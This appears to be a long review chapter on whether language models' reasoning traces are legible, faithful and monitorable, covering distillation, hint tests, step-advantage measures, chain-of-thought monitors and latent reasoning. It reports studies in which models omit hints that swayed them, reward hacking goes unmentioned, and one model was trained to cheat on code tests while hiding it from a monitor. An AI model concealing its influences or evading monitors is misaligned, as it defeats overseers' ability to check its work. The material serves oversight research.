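A student trained by imitation learns to write like its training data, and developers can choose that data. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model can drift only a limited distance from human language if it keeps improving at imitating a fixed dataset, while outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no such limit. The limit for imitation depends on the dataset, so a student trained on a teacher's gibberish would learn to write it too.

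They also compared the two kinds of training on the same three small base models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, using imitation of written solutions in some runs and outcome-based reinforcement learning in others. Three other small models then read the first 10%, 20% and so on of each trace, without seeing the question, and predicted the trained model's answer.

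For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to use, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen had less to learn. Before training, it could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after it had answered, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few and had to find new behaviour, which changed their language. If they are right, this is worrying for the most advanced models, which developers train on problems that nobody has shown them how to solve. But comparing three models can't establish this explanation, because Qwen differs from the others in many ways besides its starting ability.

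In another test, models read traces from other runs of the same kind of training. For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs understood each other's traces less well than models from separate imitation runs did. So a model may have trouble following another's traces even when both had the same starting point and training problems.

If a developer plans to use a model's traces to train other models, it has a reason to keep them easy to learn from. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, turn this reason into a reward. Their company, Sakana AI, describes the idea as "learning to teach, not solve". The teacher receives the problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects them. Its reward has two parts:

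reward = understanding − λ × surprise

The program measures a student model's understanding by giving it the problem and the explanation, then computing the probability it assigns to each token of the solution. The score combines the average log probability with the lowest one, so a single improbable token can lower the score.

This part alone would reward an explanation that just repeats the solution. The surprise penalty discourages that by comparing the teacher's probabilities for each token of the explanation with those of a student that has seen only the problem. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 100% and the student gives it 80%, the penalty for that token is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. If the student gives it only 5%, the penalty is 3.0. The teacher therefore scores better when it takes steps that the student could have predicted, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

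Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher this way and compared its explanations with R1 traces for the same 17,000 problems, which another language model had cleaned up. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three benchmarks after learning from the small teacher and 46.6% after learning from R1. For 32-billion-parameter students, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. The gains are small, but the teacher has about a hundredth of R1's parameters.

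The researchers also sorted explanations into 16 groups by reward and trained a separate student on each group. The students' scores rose with the reward (correlation above 0.89). So for a small model, explanations that are easier to follow also seem to be better training material, unlike the traces that people preferred in Bhambri's study.

Sakana AI says its new teacher's explanations are clearer than R1's traces, which sometimes contain jokes or mentions of using a calculator. But it chose its examples from cases where the teacher's reward was much higher than R1's, and it didn't ask people to rate them. The reward depends on the probabilities a Qwen model assigns to text. Qwen learned mostly from human text, so the reward should usually favour ordinary language, but people may still find the result unclear.

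### Whether an explanation is still a record of solving

The teacher had the solution from the start, so its explanation isn't a record of how it solved the problem. The explanation resembles the trace of the model that took 77 from an answer key and then wrote out a sum. Nothing in the student's training data shows that the teacher already had the solution. Cetin and colleagues move the explanation into the space meant for the student's own reasoning, and one example begins "Okay, so I need to find the range".

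The student, by contrast, has no solution to copy on a new problem, so what it writes could be a real part of its computation. The surprise penalty may make this more likely, because it favours steps that someone could plausibly take without knowing the answer.

However, the teacher's checks are suspect because it already has the result, so it is unlikely to find an error when it writes that it will verify a step. A student trained on thousands of successful checks may learn to copy only their wording. R1's traces carry some of the same risk because DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers, but they do contain false starts from real attempts.

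Cetin and colleagues measured their students' accuracy but didn't test whether the checks in the students' traces catch mistakes. One could test this by inserting a mistake into a student's trace just before a check and counting how often the student notices it. If students of the new teacher missed more mistakes than students of R1, their traces, though easier to read, would be less useful as evidence that the model had checked its work.

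## Whether the trace drives the answer and reports what influenced it

A trace can be easy to read and still have little to do with the answer. Researchers test for this by cutting, resampling or editing the trace to see whether the answer changes, or by planting a hint in the prompt to see whether the model mentions it in the trace. The two tests can give different results, because a model may rely on its trace and still leave out the hint.

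### How much a single step matters

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. They cut a finished trace just before the step and let the model write 50 new continuations, then do the same with a cut just after the step.

advantage = P( same final answer | trace including the step ) − P( same final answer | trace before the step )

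"Same" means the answer that the original trace reached, whether right or wrong.

In one of their examples, a trace for a geometry problem contains two similar self-checks. The first is for an error in the problem setup, and the second, 85 steps later, is for an error in the coordinates of point A. The first check didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of about 0.42.

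Advantage identifies the steps that change a model's chance of success, but an answer may also depend on steps that don't. Suppose a strong model evaluates a long logical expression and gets it right every time. The answer depends on each sub-expression, but the model would almost always have worked out the same sub-expression anyway. Its chance of success is close to 100% before and after the step, so the step has almost no advantage.

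The estimates are also noisy. With 50 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps and call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

The method takes a lot of compute, because a trace of 300 steps needs about 15,000 continuations. Most of the study ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without their thinking mode, which produces long reasoning traces. Only the smallest model also ran with it on.

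### Finding the turning points by reading

Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could pick out these steps from the text. Even a perfect judge couldn't score perfectly because the labels are estimates, so the researchers calculated a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half.

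The best untrained judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Training the judges on labelled traces helped, but mostly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that a trained judge ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, compared with a ceiling of 72%.

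This difference may arise partly because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which a judge can find without understanding the reasoning. The step where a correct solution comes together is harder to recognise, and it is usually the one readers most want to find.

These results come from mathematics problems and one family of models, and the judges weren't the strongest available, so stronger ones might be more accurate. But among the trained judges, larger models were hardly more accurate than small ones, which suggests that some of the information the judges needed isn't in the text.

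### A high chance of success from the start

Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a *correct* answer at each step of a trace. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this chance was above 50% at every step, including the first, in 24% of traces with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. The researchers had left out the longest 19% of the thinking traces, which probably came from harder problems. Even if none of those had been above 50% throughout, the share with thinking mode on would still be about 49%.

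They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to write. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the model still writes out the rest of its reasoning when they estimate its chance of a correct answer at the first step. A model that always worked out long sums correctly in writing would also have a high chance at the first step, even without knowing the answers in advance. The 61% therefore shows that the model's reasoning has become more reliable, but not that the reasoning is unnecessary.

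Wrong answers developed differently. With thinking mode on, 12.4% of wrong solutions were already likely at the first step to end in the wrong answer they eventually gave, compared with 1% to 3% with it off. Another 59% moved towards their wrong answer gradually, so a reader looking for one decisive mistake would often find none.

### Distilled models compared with others

A more direct way to find out whether a model has an answer before it writes a trace is to make it answer immediately. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight models on multiple-choice questions, and compared each immediate answer with the answer after a full trace. The answer changed in 65% of cases for three models distilled from R1, in 24% for two reasoning models (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B), and in 25% for three instruction-tuned models that hadn't been trained to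 write long traces.

This is the most direct comparison of distilled models with others, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the distilled ones rely heavily on their traces. But the accuracy figures for three related models show that the 65% mixes two different things. Each cell gives accuracy without a trace, then with one:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | QwQ-32B | R1's Qwen 32B student |
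|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CSQA) | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| Law-school reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| Law-school logic games | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

On logic games and science, the student and QwQ-32B both did much better with a trace than without one. On reading comprehension, the student did just as well without one. The two models differed most on everyday knowledge, where the student's immediate answers were no better than guesses among five options.

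The student still has this knowledge, since it scored 86% after writing a trace. It has probably become bad at answering immediately, because DeepSeek trained it mostly on answers that follow long traces. A random guess among five options will differ from the final answer 80% of the time, so poor first answers produce a high rate of change by themselves. The 65% therefore doesn't show that distillation makes reasoning in general two and a half times as influential.

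Lewis-Lim and colleagues also asked the students for an answer after every step. The students' confidence in their final answer often jumped near the end of the trace, sometimes at the last step. The researchers take this as a sign that the whole trace was needed. But the last step often states the answer, which would itself make the model confident in it.

A model can also need a trace without needing its content, as the maze models trained on swapped traces showed. A small experiment in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether a student learns to weight sentences as its teacher does. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on traces from R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the two models were more similar in which sentences their attention concentrated on. This suggests that distillation passes on more than wording, but strong attention to a sentence doesn't prove that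 the sentence affects the answer.

### When the model settles on an answer early

Probing a model's activations is another way to check whether the later part of a trace affects the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations of R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still writing. The probes could predict it much earlier than a monitor reading the trace, especially on easy questions that mostly test recall. Stopping the model when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on these questions and up to 30% on graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy.

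So on an easy question, much of R1's trace may come after the model has settled on its answer. But the researchers found backtracking and "aha" moments almost only in responses where the probes also showed large changes of belief. They conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty. Hu, Ward and colleagues, by contrast, found that "wait" looked more like a reflex in R1's 7-billion-parameter student. The student may have copied the wording without the uncertainty behind it, but nobody has compared R1 and the student with the same test. A response could also contain both a real change of belief and some empty hesitation.

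*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on distillation. Like the study of Leela's forgotten puzzles, it uses the logit lens to estimate when the correct answer becomes visible in the activations. It compares this with when the trace first states the answer. The score is the share of steps at which the activations and the trace agree. If the answer to a ten-step trace is visible in the activations from step 3 but stated in the trace only from step 8, the two disagree on steps 3 to 7 and the score is 50%.

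| Size | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | R1's student |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Distillation had no consistent effect on the score. The task mattered far more, with scores for individual models and tasks ranging from 4% to over 90%. At 32 billion parameters, distillation changed the kind of disagreement. The student wrote fewer steps during which its estimated belief stayed the same, but more steps at which its activations clearly conflicted with the text.

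These scores measure only when the model settles on an answer. A proof can still be useful to a reader if the model guessed the result first, and later steps may check the guess even if they rarely change it. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps after the model had settled, accuracy hardly changed, so most of that text wasn't needed to produce the answers.

### Planting a hint

None of these experiments shows whether a trace accurately reports what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by deliberately introducing a known influence.

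In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models factual multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One question asks which culture was previously known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chooses the Mississippian culture without a hint, but switches to Hohokam when told that a Stanford professor thinks that is the answer. In one trace, the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply claims that the Hohokam were known for their mounds.

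Chua and Evans kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They then used a judge model to check whether the trace included a statement that the hint had influenced the choice. Repeating the hint's wording didn't count.

| Hint | R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 47% | 68% | 13% |
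| A black square beside the correct answers in earlier examples | 25% | 17% | 35% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 16% | 47% | 2% |
| An answer falsely presented as the model's own | 6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which was made from the same base model as R1, mentioned the professor only 7% of the time. The reasoning models mentioned hints much more often than ordinary models did, but for most kinds of hint, they still left it out more often than not. When a user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model reported that the question had changed its answer.

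A model could also score well by reporting that the hint influenced its answer every time, even when it had no effect. Chua and Evans checked for this by counting false alarms, and the reasoning models still scored much higher overall than the non-reasoning models.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Further outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the rate modestly before the gains levelled off. When this training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

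The last figure is unsurprising under an outcome reward, since a model that can copy a hint earns no extra reward for mentioning it. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Why the percentages vary so much

Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% from Chen's study. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the new judge counted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement.

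The choice of judge can change the result a lot. For hints that cited a professor, a method that started with a keyword search counted 97.3% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, while a judge that assessed whether the answer depended on the hint counted 53.9%. Most of the traces evidently mentioned the professor, but many didn't present the hint as the reason for the answer. A single percentage for R1's faithfulness therefore means very little unless we know the hint and the judge, and comparisons within one study are safer.

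Young concludes that training method and model family predict the mention rate better than size does. Size was a poor predictor, but the 12 models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

### Students mention obvious hints

Distillation passes on part of R1's tendency to mention hints. Chua and Evans found that R1's 70-billion-parameter Llama student mentioned the professor 48% of the time, while the instruction-tuned Llama almost never did. The student mentioned the black square only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for R1.

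Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller students. The three students scored between 33% and 51% when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, the two smallest students scored between 0% and 7%, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 17% or 41%, depending on the questions. QwQ-32B scored 33% and 72%. The instruction-tuned models never scored above 11% with either hint.

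A student model sees many examples of R1 discussing what the user said, so it could easily learn to mention a professor the user brought up. It sees far fewer examples of R1 commenting on metadata. If this difference affects what the student reports, its failure to mention an unusual influence is weaker evidence that the influence was absent than the same omission by R1.

But the instruction-tuned models can write about a professor perfectly well, so their low scores also need an explanation. Chua and Evans suspect that the reward models used in training caused the low scores. They took pairs of traces from reasoning models that reached the same hinted answer, one mentioning the hint and the other not, and had GPT-4o rate how well each followed instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the trace that omitted the hint higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the traces.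 An outcome reward would be the same for both traces, since it depends only on the final answer.

GPT-4o is only a stand-in for the reward models that developers actually used, so this evidence is indirect. But it suggests how a developer could unintentionally teach a model to hide influences, and the same could happen if a developer graded traces by accident. Length penalties may also contribute. When Chua and Evans always picked the shorter trace of a pair, they picked the one that hid the hint 69% to 82% of the time.

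### Traces that matter and still leave out the hint

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that in the two smaller models distilled from R1, confidence in the hinted answer often grew during the trace, even when the trace never mentioned the hint. In these cases, the written steps helped lead the model to the answer, rather than just making up reasons for one it had already picked, but they left out the hint's influence.

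The opposite also happened in QwQ-32B, where confidence in the hinted answer was often high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace explicitly reported that the model was following the hint. Such a trace is accurate about the influence but has little effect on the answer.

Du and colleagues applied their step measure to the same kind of case. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with thinking mode on, 100 stories from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral disputes. Most readers had judged the person telling each story to be in the wrong, and a hint suggested the opposite. The hint raised the model's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

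The model may still have used what it wrote. If 95% of continuations already end in the hinted answer, a step can raise that share by at most five points, which is below Du's threshold of ten. Even a sentence like "the expert disagrees, so I'll change my answer" would count as inconsequential if the model nearly always wrote something similar.

The step measure therefore misses influences that act from the start and stay constant. Hint tests detect these influences, but only the ones someone thought to plant as hints. They also don't check whether the rest of the trace is true or useful, since a model could mention the professor and make up every other reason it gives.

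### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

Repeating a hint test at many points in a training run shows whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes the hints easier or harder to detect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) did this with R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and Qwen3-4B, which had both already learned to write long traces. They trained versions of each model on different kinds of problems for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged from the traces whether the hint had influenced the answer.

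monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 60% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
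| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Most of the improvement came early, and with mathematics alone some of it was later lost. The early figures are probably too high because Xiong and colleagues took the best score from the first 300 steps. If scores vary by chance, the best of several will be above the starting point even without real improvement. The later figures are measured from that peak, so they are more likely to show a loss.

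The type of problem still seems to matter. Training on instructions that a program can check, such as keeping to a required format, gave the largest early gain in monitorability. It also helped when Xiong and colleagues added it at the end, after 600 steps on other problems. But better monitorability didn't reliably come with better performance, and training the small student only on such instructions made it considerably worse at other tasks.

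The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The small student's score averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. The researchers think it solved too few of the hard problems to learn much from the reward. If so, the result may not apply to a stronger model that can solve them.

### What the early gains come from

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to responses becoming less varied during training, since a monitor may find a small set of familiar patterns easier to read. On medical questions, the correlation between the variety of the small student's responses and its monitorability was about −0.82. But many things change together during training, so this correlation can't prove that the loss of variety caused the improvement.

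They also measured what the models attended to. Monitorability rose when the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, and it tended to fall when the answer attended more to the trace. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt will probably mention them more often. That would raise its monitorability score even if its answer depended no more on the reasoning than before.

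Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the answer does rely on the trace. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability tended to follow the altered conclusion more often. The small student showed the same link in mathematics, but not consistently elsewhere. The evidence for narrower outputs is therefore stronger than the evidence against reliance on the trace, and Qwen3-4B may have come to produce narrower outputs and also rely more on its trace.

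### Larger models at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers much larger models and more than hints. Its 13 evaluations fall into three groups. Some change the model's situation and test whether a monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether a monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether a monitor can predict a property of the output, such as cheating on a programming task.

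OpenAI tracked these scores over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This agrees with the early gains in Xiong's small models and shows no sign of the private language that Demski feared. But OpenAI stresses that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. An average over many evaluations can also hide low scores on some of them. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model is being swayed to please the user.

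The same work is the closest test so far of Kidd's hope that longer reasoning would put more of a model's thinking where people can read it. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes on the same problems and let each think for different lengths of time. A small model that thought for longer could match a larger one that answered quickly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of the advantage is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one was a clear outlier.

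In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, raising the maximum trace length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. This differs from OpenAI's result but doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI varied how long a model thinks after training.

### How many real influences a monitor catches

An evaluation can count a monitor as successful for detecting a hint that didn't change the answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 with it. The hint then caused about 30 of those 50 answers. If the monitor flags 30 of the 50 traces, it may have caught all 30 cases where the hint changed the answer, or as few as 10 of them (33%). In the worst case, the other 20 flags are on runs that would have given the same answer without the hint.

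Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that the sensitivity measure in OpenAI's hint-style evaluations gives the best case, and they derive the worst case to go with it:

(s + R − 1) / R ≤ true detection rate ≤ s / R

Here s is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and R is the share that the hint must have caused. In the example both are 0.6. A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. If the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, R is 1 and the two limits are equal, so the best hints for such tests point to answers the model would never have chosen otherwise.

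### Training a model to be monitored

Two papers from October 2026 treat monitorability as a training goal. Fu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer, an important fact or a reason to lie. In their distillation method, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and gets extra guidance to explain how it uses or rejects the influence. The student learns to write the same traces without that guidance. Two other methods use rewards from a judge and feedback on the student's own traces.

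All three generally made the models easier to monitor, and the scores usually rose whether they were based on the upper or the lower limit. In one test of Qwen3.5-4B, however, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22, so Fu and colleagues don't claim that the true detection rate improved in every case. Their result shows that distillation doesn't in itself make models harder to monitor, because a student can also copy a teacher's habit of naming what influenced its answers.

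Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, don't tell the model which influences to mention. They sample several traces for the same prompt and reward each trace for making its own output easier to predict than the other traces do:

reward = ln( P( output | its own trace ) / average P( output | each sampled trace ) )

The full version divides this by the length of the output. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is then 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the trace doesn't help predict it and the reward is 0.

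A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links traces to outputs. To discourage that, the training penalizes the model when it starts to draw different outputs from the same trace. The training also focuses on the least informative traces, because the model could otherwise raise the average by improving traces that were already good.

One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated much less often. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because another version, rewarded only for longer traces, wrote about as much, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

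They also trained R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on prompts that might lead to harmful answers. A monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe, and a probe made the same prediction from the activations. On SORRY-Bench, a set of such prompts, the monitor's accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe cases) rose from 64.5% to 69.8%, and the probe's rose from 68.5% to 73.6%. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, so the predictions didn't improve just because the model had become safer. By this measure, the same training made both the text and the activations easier to interpret.

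It may also have made the traces matter more, but this is less clear. Anwar and colleagues applied a version of Du's step test to GPT-OSS-20B on Scruples. The share of traces containing a consequential passage rose from 24% to 32% with a hint in the prompt and from 15% to 18% without one. Each figure is uncertain by seven points or more, and the traces had roughly doubled in length, which gives a consequential passage more chances to appear.

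The untrained GPT-OSS-20B also had more consequential traces with the hint than without it (24% against 15%), whereas Du's small Qwen model had far fewer with the hint. The increase in GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance, but it clearly had no drop as large as Qwen's. A hint may directly determine one model's answer but lead another to argue against the hint in its trace. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet established whether their gains would last through further capability training, or hold for a model that is actively trying to avoid detection.

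## When the reasoning is distilled out of the text

Some training shortens or removes the reasoning trace, usually because long traces take a lot of time and compute to produce. If the model still reaches the right answers, it must be doing the missing work in its activations, so an inspector has to look for it there.

### Removing the trace one token at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber train a model to write out every step, then delete the first token of the trace from the training examples, train the model further, delete the next token, and so on. They call this stepwise internalisation. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), instead trained a student model to work from predictions of a teacher's activations. With GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 117 million parameters), the earlier method got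 97% of four-digit multiplications right but only 10% of five-digit ones.

In the worked example, 12 × 34, the trace contains the products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The model writes every number with its last digit first, so the answer 408 appears as "8 0 4".

| Stage | Trace before the answer | What an inspector can still check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | Both products and the addition |
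| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | The second product and one digit of the first |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | The second product |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | The second product |
| 4 | 6 3 | The second product, since its last digit is always 0 |
| 5 | 3 | Only the first digit of the second product |
| 6 | (none) | Only the answer |

Suppose the model answers 418. At stage 0, the trace shows whether it multiplied or added wrongly. At stage 2, the inspector can subtract 360 from 418 to get 58, but can't tell whether the model calculated 12 × 4 as 58 or got the correct 48 and then added wrongly. At stage 6, the inspector can't tell where the mistake happened.

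Deng and colleagues used stepwise internalisation to train GPT-2 Small on longer multiplications:

| Digits in each number | Steps written out | Trained on answers alone | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

With nine digits, the full trace had 246 tokens, and the model answered 11 times faster without it. With 11 digits, the model couldn't internalise the whole trace, but with part of it removed, the model still got over 70% right at four times the speed. The training is also fragile. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

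### How a model multiplies without the steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked inside a two-layer model trained this way to multiply four-digit numbers. The model got every problem right, while the same network trained on answers alone got less than 1% right.

Attention heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. For 12 × 34, this amounts to working column by column: 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 (write 0, carry 1), then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. A linear probe predicted these column totals much more accurately in this model than in the model that failed.

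The column totals differ from the products the model had learned to write down, so someone searching the activations for 48 and 360 might be looking for steps the model no longer takes.

Bai and colleagues also trained a model without any traces, but added an objective that made the column totals predictable by a linear probe. This model learned to multiply too. The objective lets researchers read a known intermediate result from the model, but to design such an objective they must already know a suitable algorithm.

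### Training on answers alone

In 2024, Yu and colleagues described a more direct method, which trains a model to immediately give the final answers it previously reached through long reasoning. A multiplication problem has the same correct answer however it is solved, so for multiplication this is no different from the training that left GPT-2 Small at 1% accuracy on five digits. The method can work only where the model can learn a short route from question to answer. Gradual removal also produces a series of models with shorter and shorter traces, so a researcher could look for each step in the activations just after it disappears from the text.

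Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point to a similar limit in the maze experiments of Lehnert and colleagues. On small mazes, models trained only on finished plans did about as well as smaller models that wrote out the A* search. As the mazes grew, so did the advantage of the models that wrote out their search. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model can internalise the reasoning for a small maze, but that this becomes harder as mazes get more complex.

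However, the plan-only models were never trained on search traces, so nobody had tried to move a search from their text into their activations. This matters because in multiplication, gradually removing the reasoning text worked at nine digits, while training on answers alone failed at five. The maze results therefore show a limit of direct training, and models trained by gradual removal might solve larger mazes. Researchers could test this by deleting the A* traces bit by bit and recording the maze size at which accuracy collapses.

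### A long trace can stand for a short computation

The maze results fit the argument that long computations have to pass through text. The multiplication result is also compatible with it, even though 12 layers replaced a trace of 246 tokens, because the digit products don't depend on one another and the network can compute many of them at once. Twelve layers of GPT-2's width also allow about 750 elementary steps in a row, by Sheffield and colleagues' formula.

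*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses an even clearer case, finding whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 16 bits, a model can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Written out, this takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps, but they fall into four levels, and the steps within each level can run in parallel. The paper's training schedule therefore removes the trace in chunks that match the levels.

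The length of a trace is a poor guide to whether a model needs it, because the depth argument applies only to steps that depend on the results of earlier steps. A reasoning model's trace may contain many steps that don't, such as several independent attempts at the same problem, which a network could in principle run in parallel.

### Continuous thoughts

Latent reasoning models use extra passes through the network to reason without writing the steps in words. Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) feeds the last layer's output vector back in as the next input without converting it to a token. Its training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps and replaces them one after another with such vectors (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026).

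CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model in two modes at once. It minimises

L = − log P( steps, answer | question ) − log P( answer | question, latent states ) + γ | h(written) − h(latent) |

The first term teaches the model to write out its steps, and the second teaches it to answer after a fixed number of latent states, usually six. The third pushes the latent mode to reach the same activations (h) as the written mode at the token just before the answer, and γ sets this term's weight. Unless someone can read the latent states, six of them make the longest unreadable chain of computation about seven times as long.

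In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on school mathematics, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 30.1% when trained on answers alone, 35.7% with Coconut, 56.0% with CODI and 59.4% with written steps. CODI seems to keep nearly all the benefit of the written steps, but unlike the answer-only model, it is trained on those steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe separated the effect of latent states from the effect of training on written steps. Each model they trained could use the same weights to answer directly, after written steps or after latent states. Compared with answering directly, using latent states changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points in mathematics, depending on the model, and by at most 0.4 points on two sets of logic puzzles. Most of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning therefore came from training on the written steps.

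### Reading the latent states

Because a latent state takes the place of a token, researchers can project it onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and list the most likely tokens. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the task is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. The most likely token is 30 for one of Coconut's latent states, 40 for a later one, and 70, the answer, for the last.

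Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely tokens of each latent state for complete solutions. When they also allowed numbers from the question, they found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. They found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the matches. Without the numbers from the question, three of the four models had a complete solution in only 8% to 17% of correct cases, because their latent states mostly hold results and not the numbers used to compute them.

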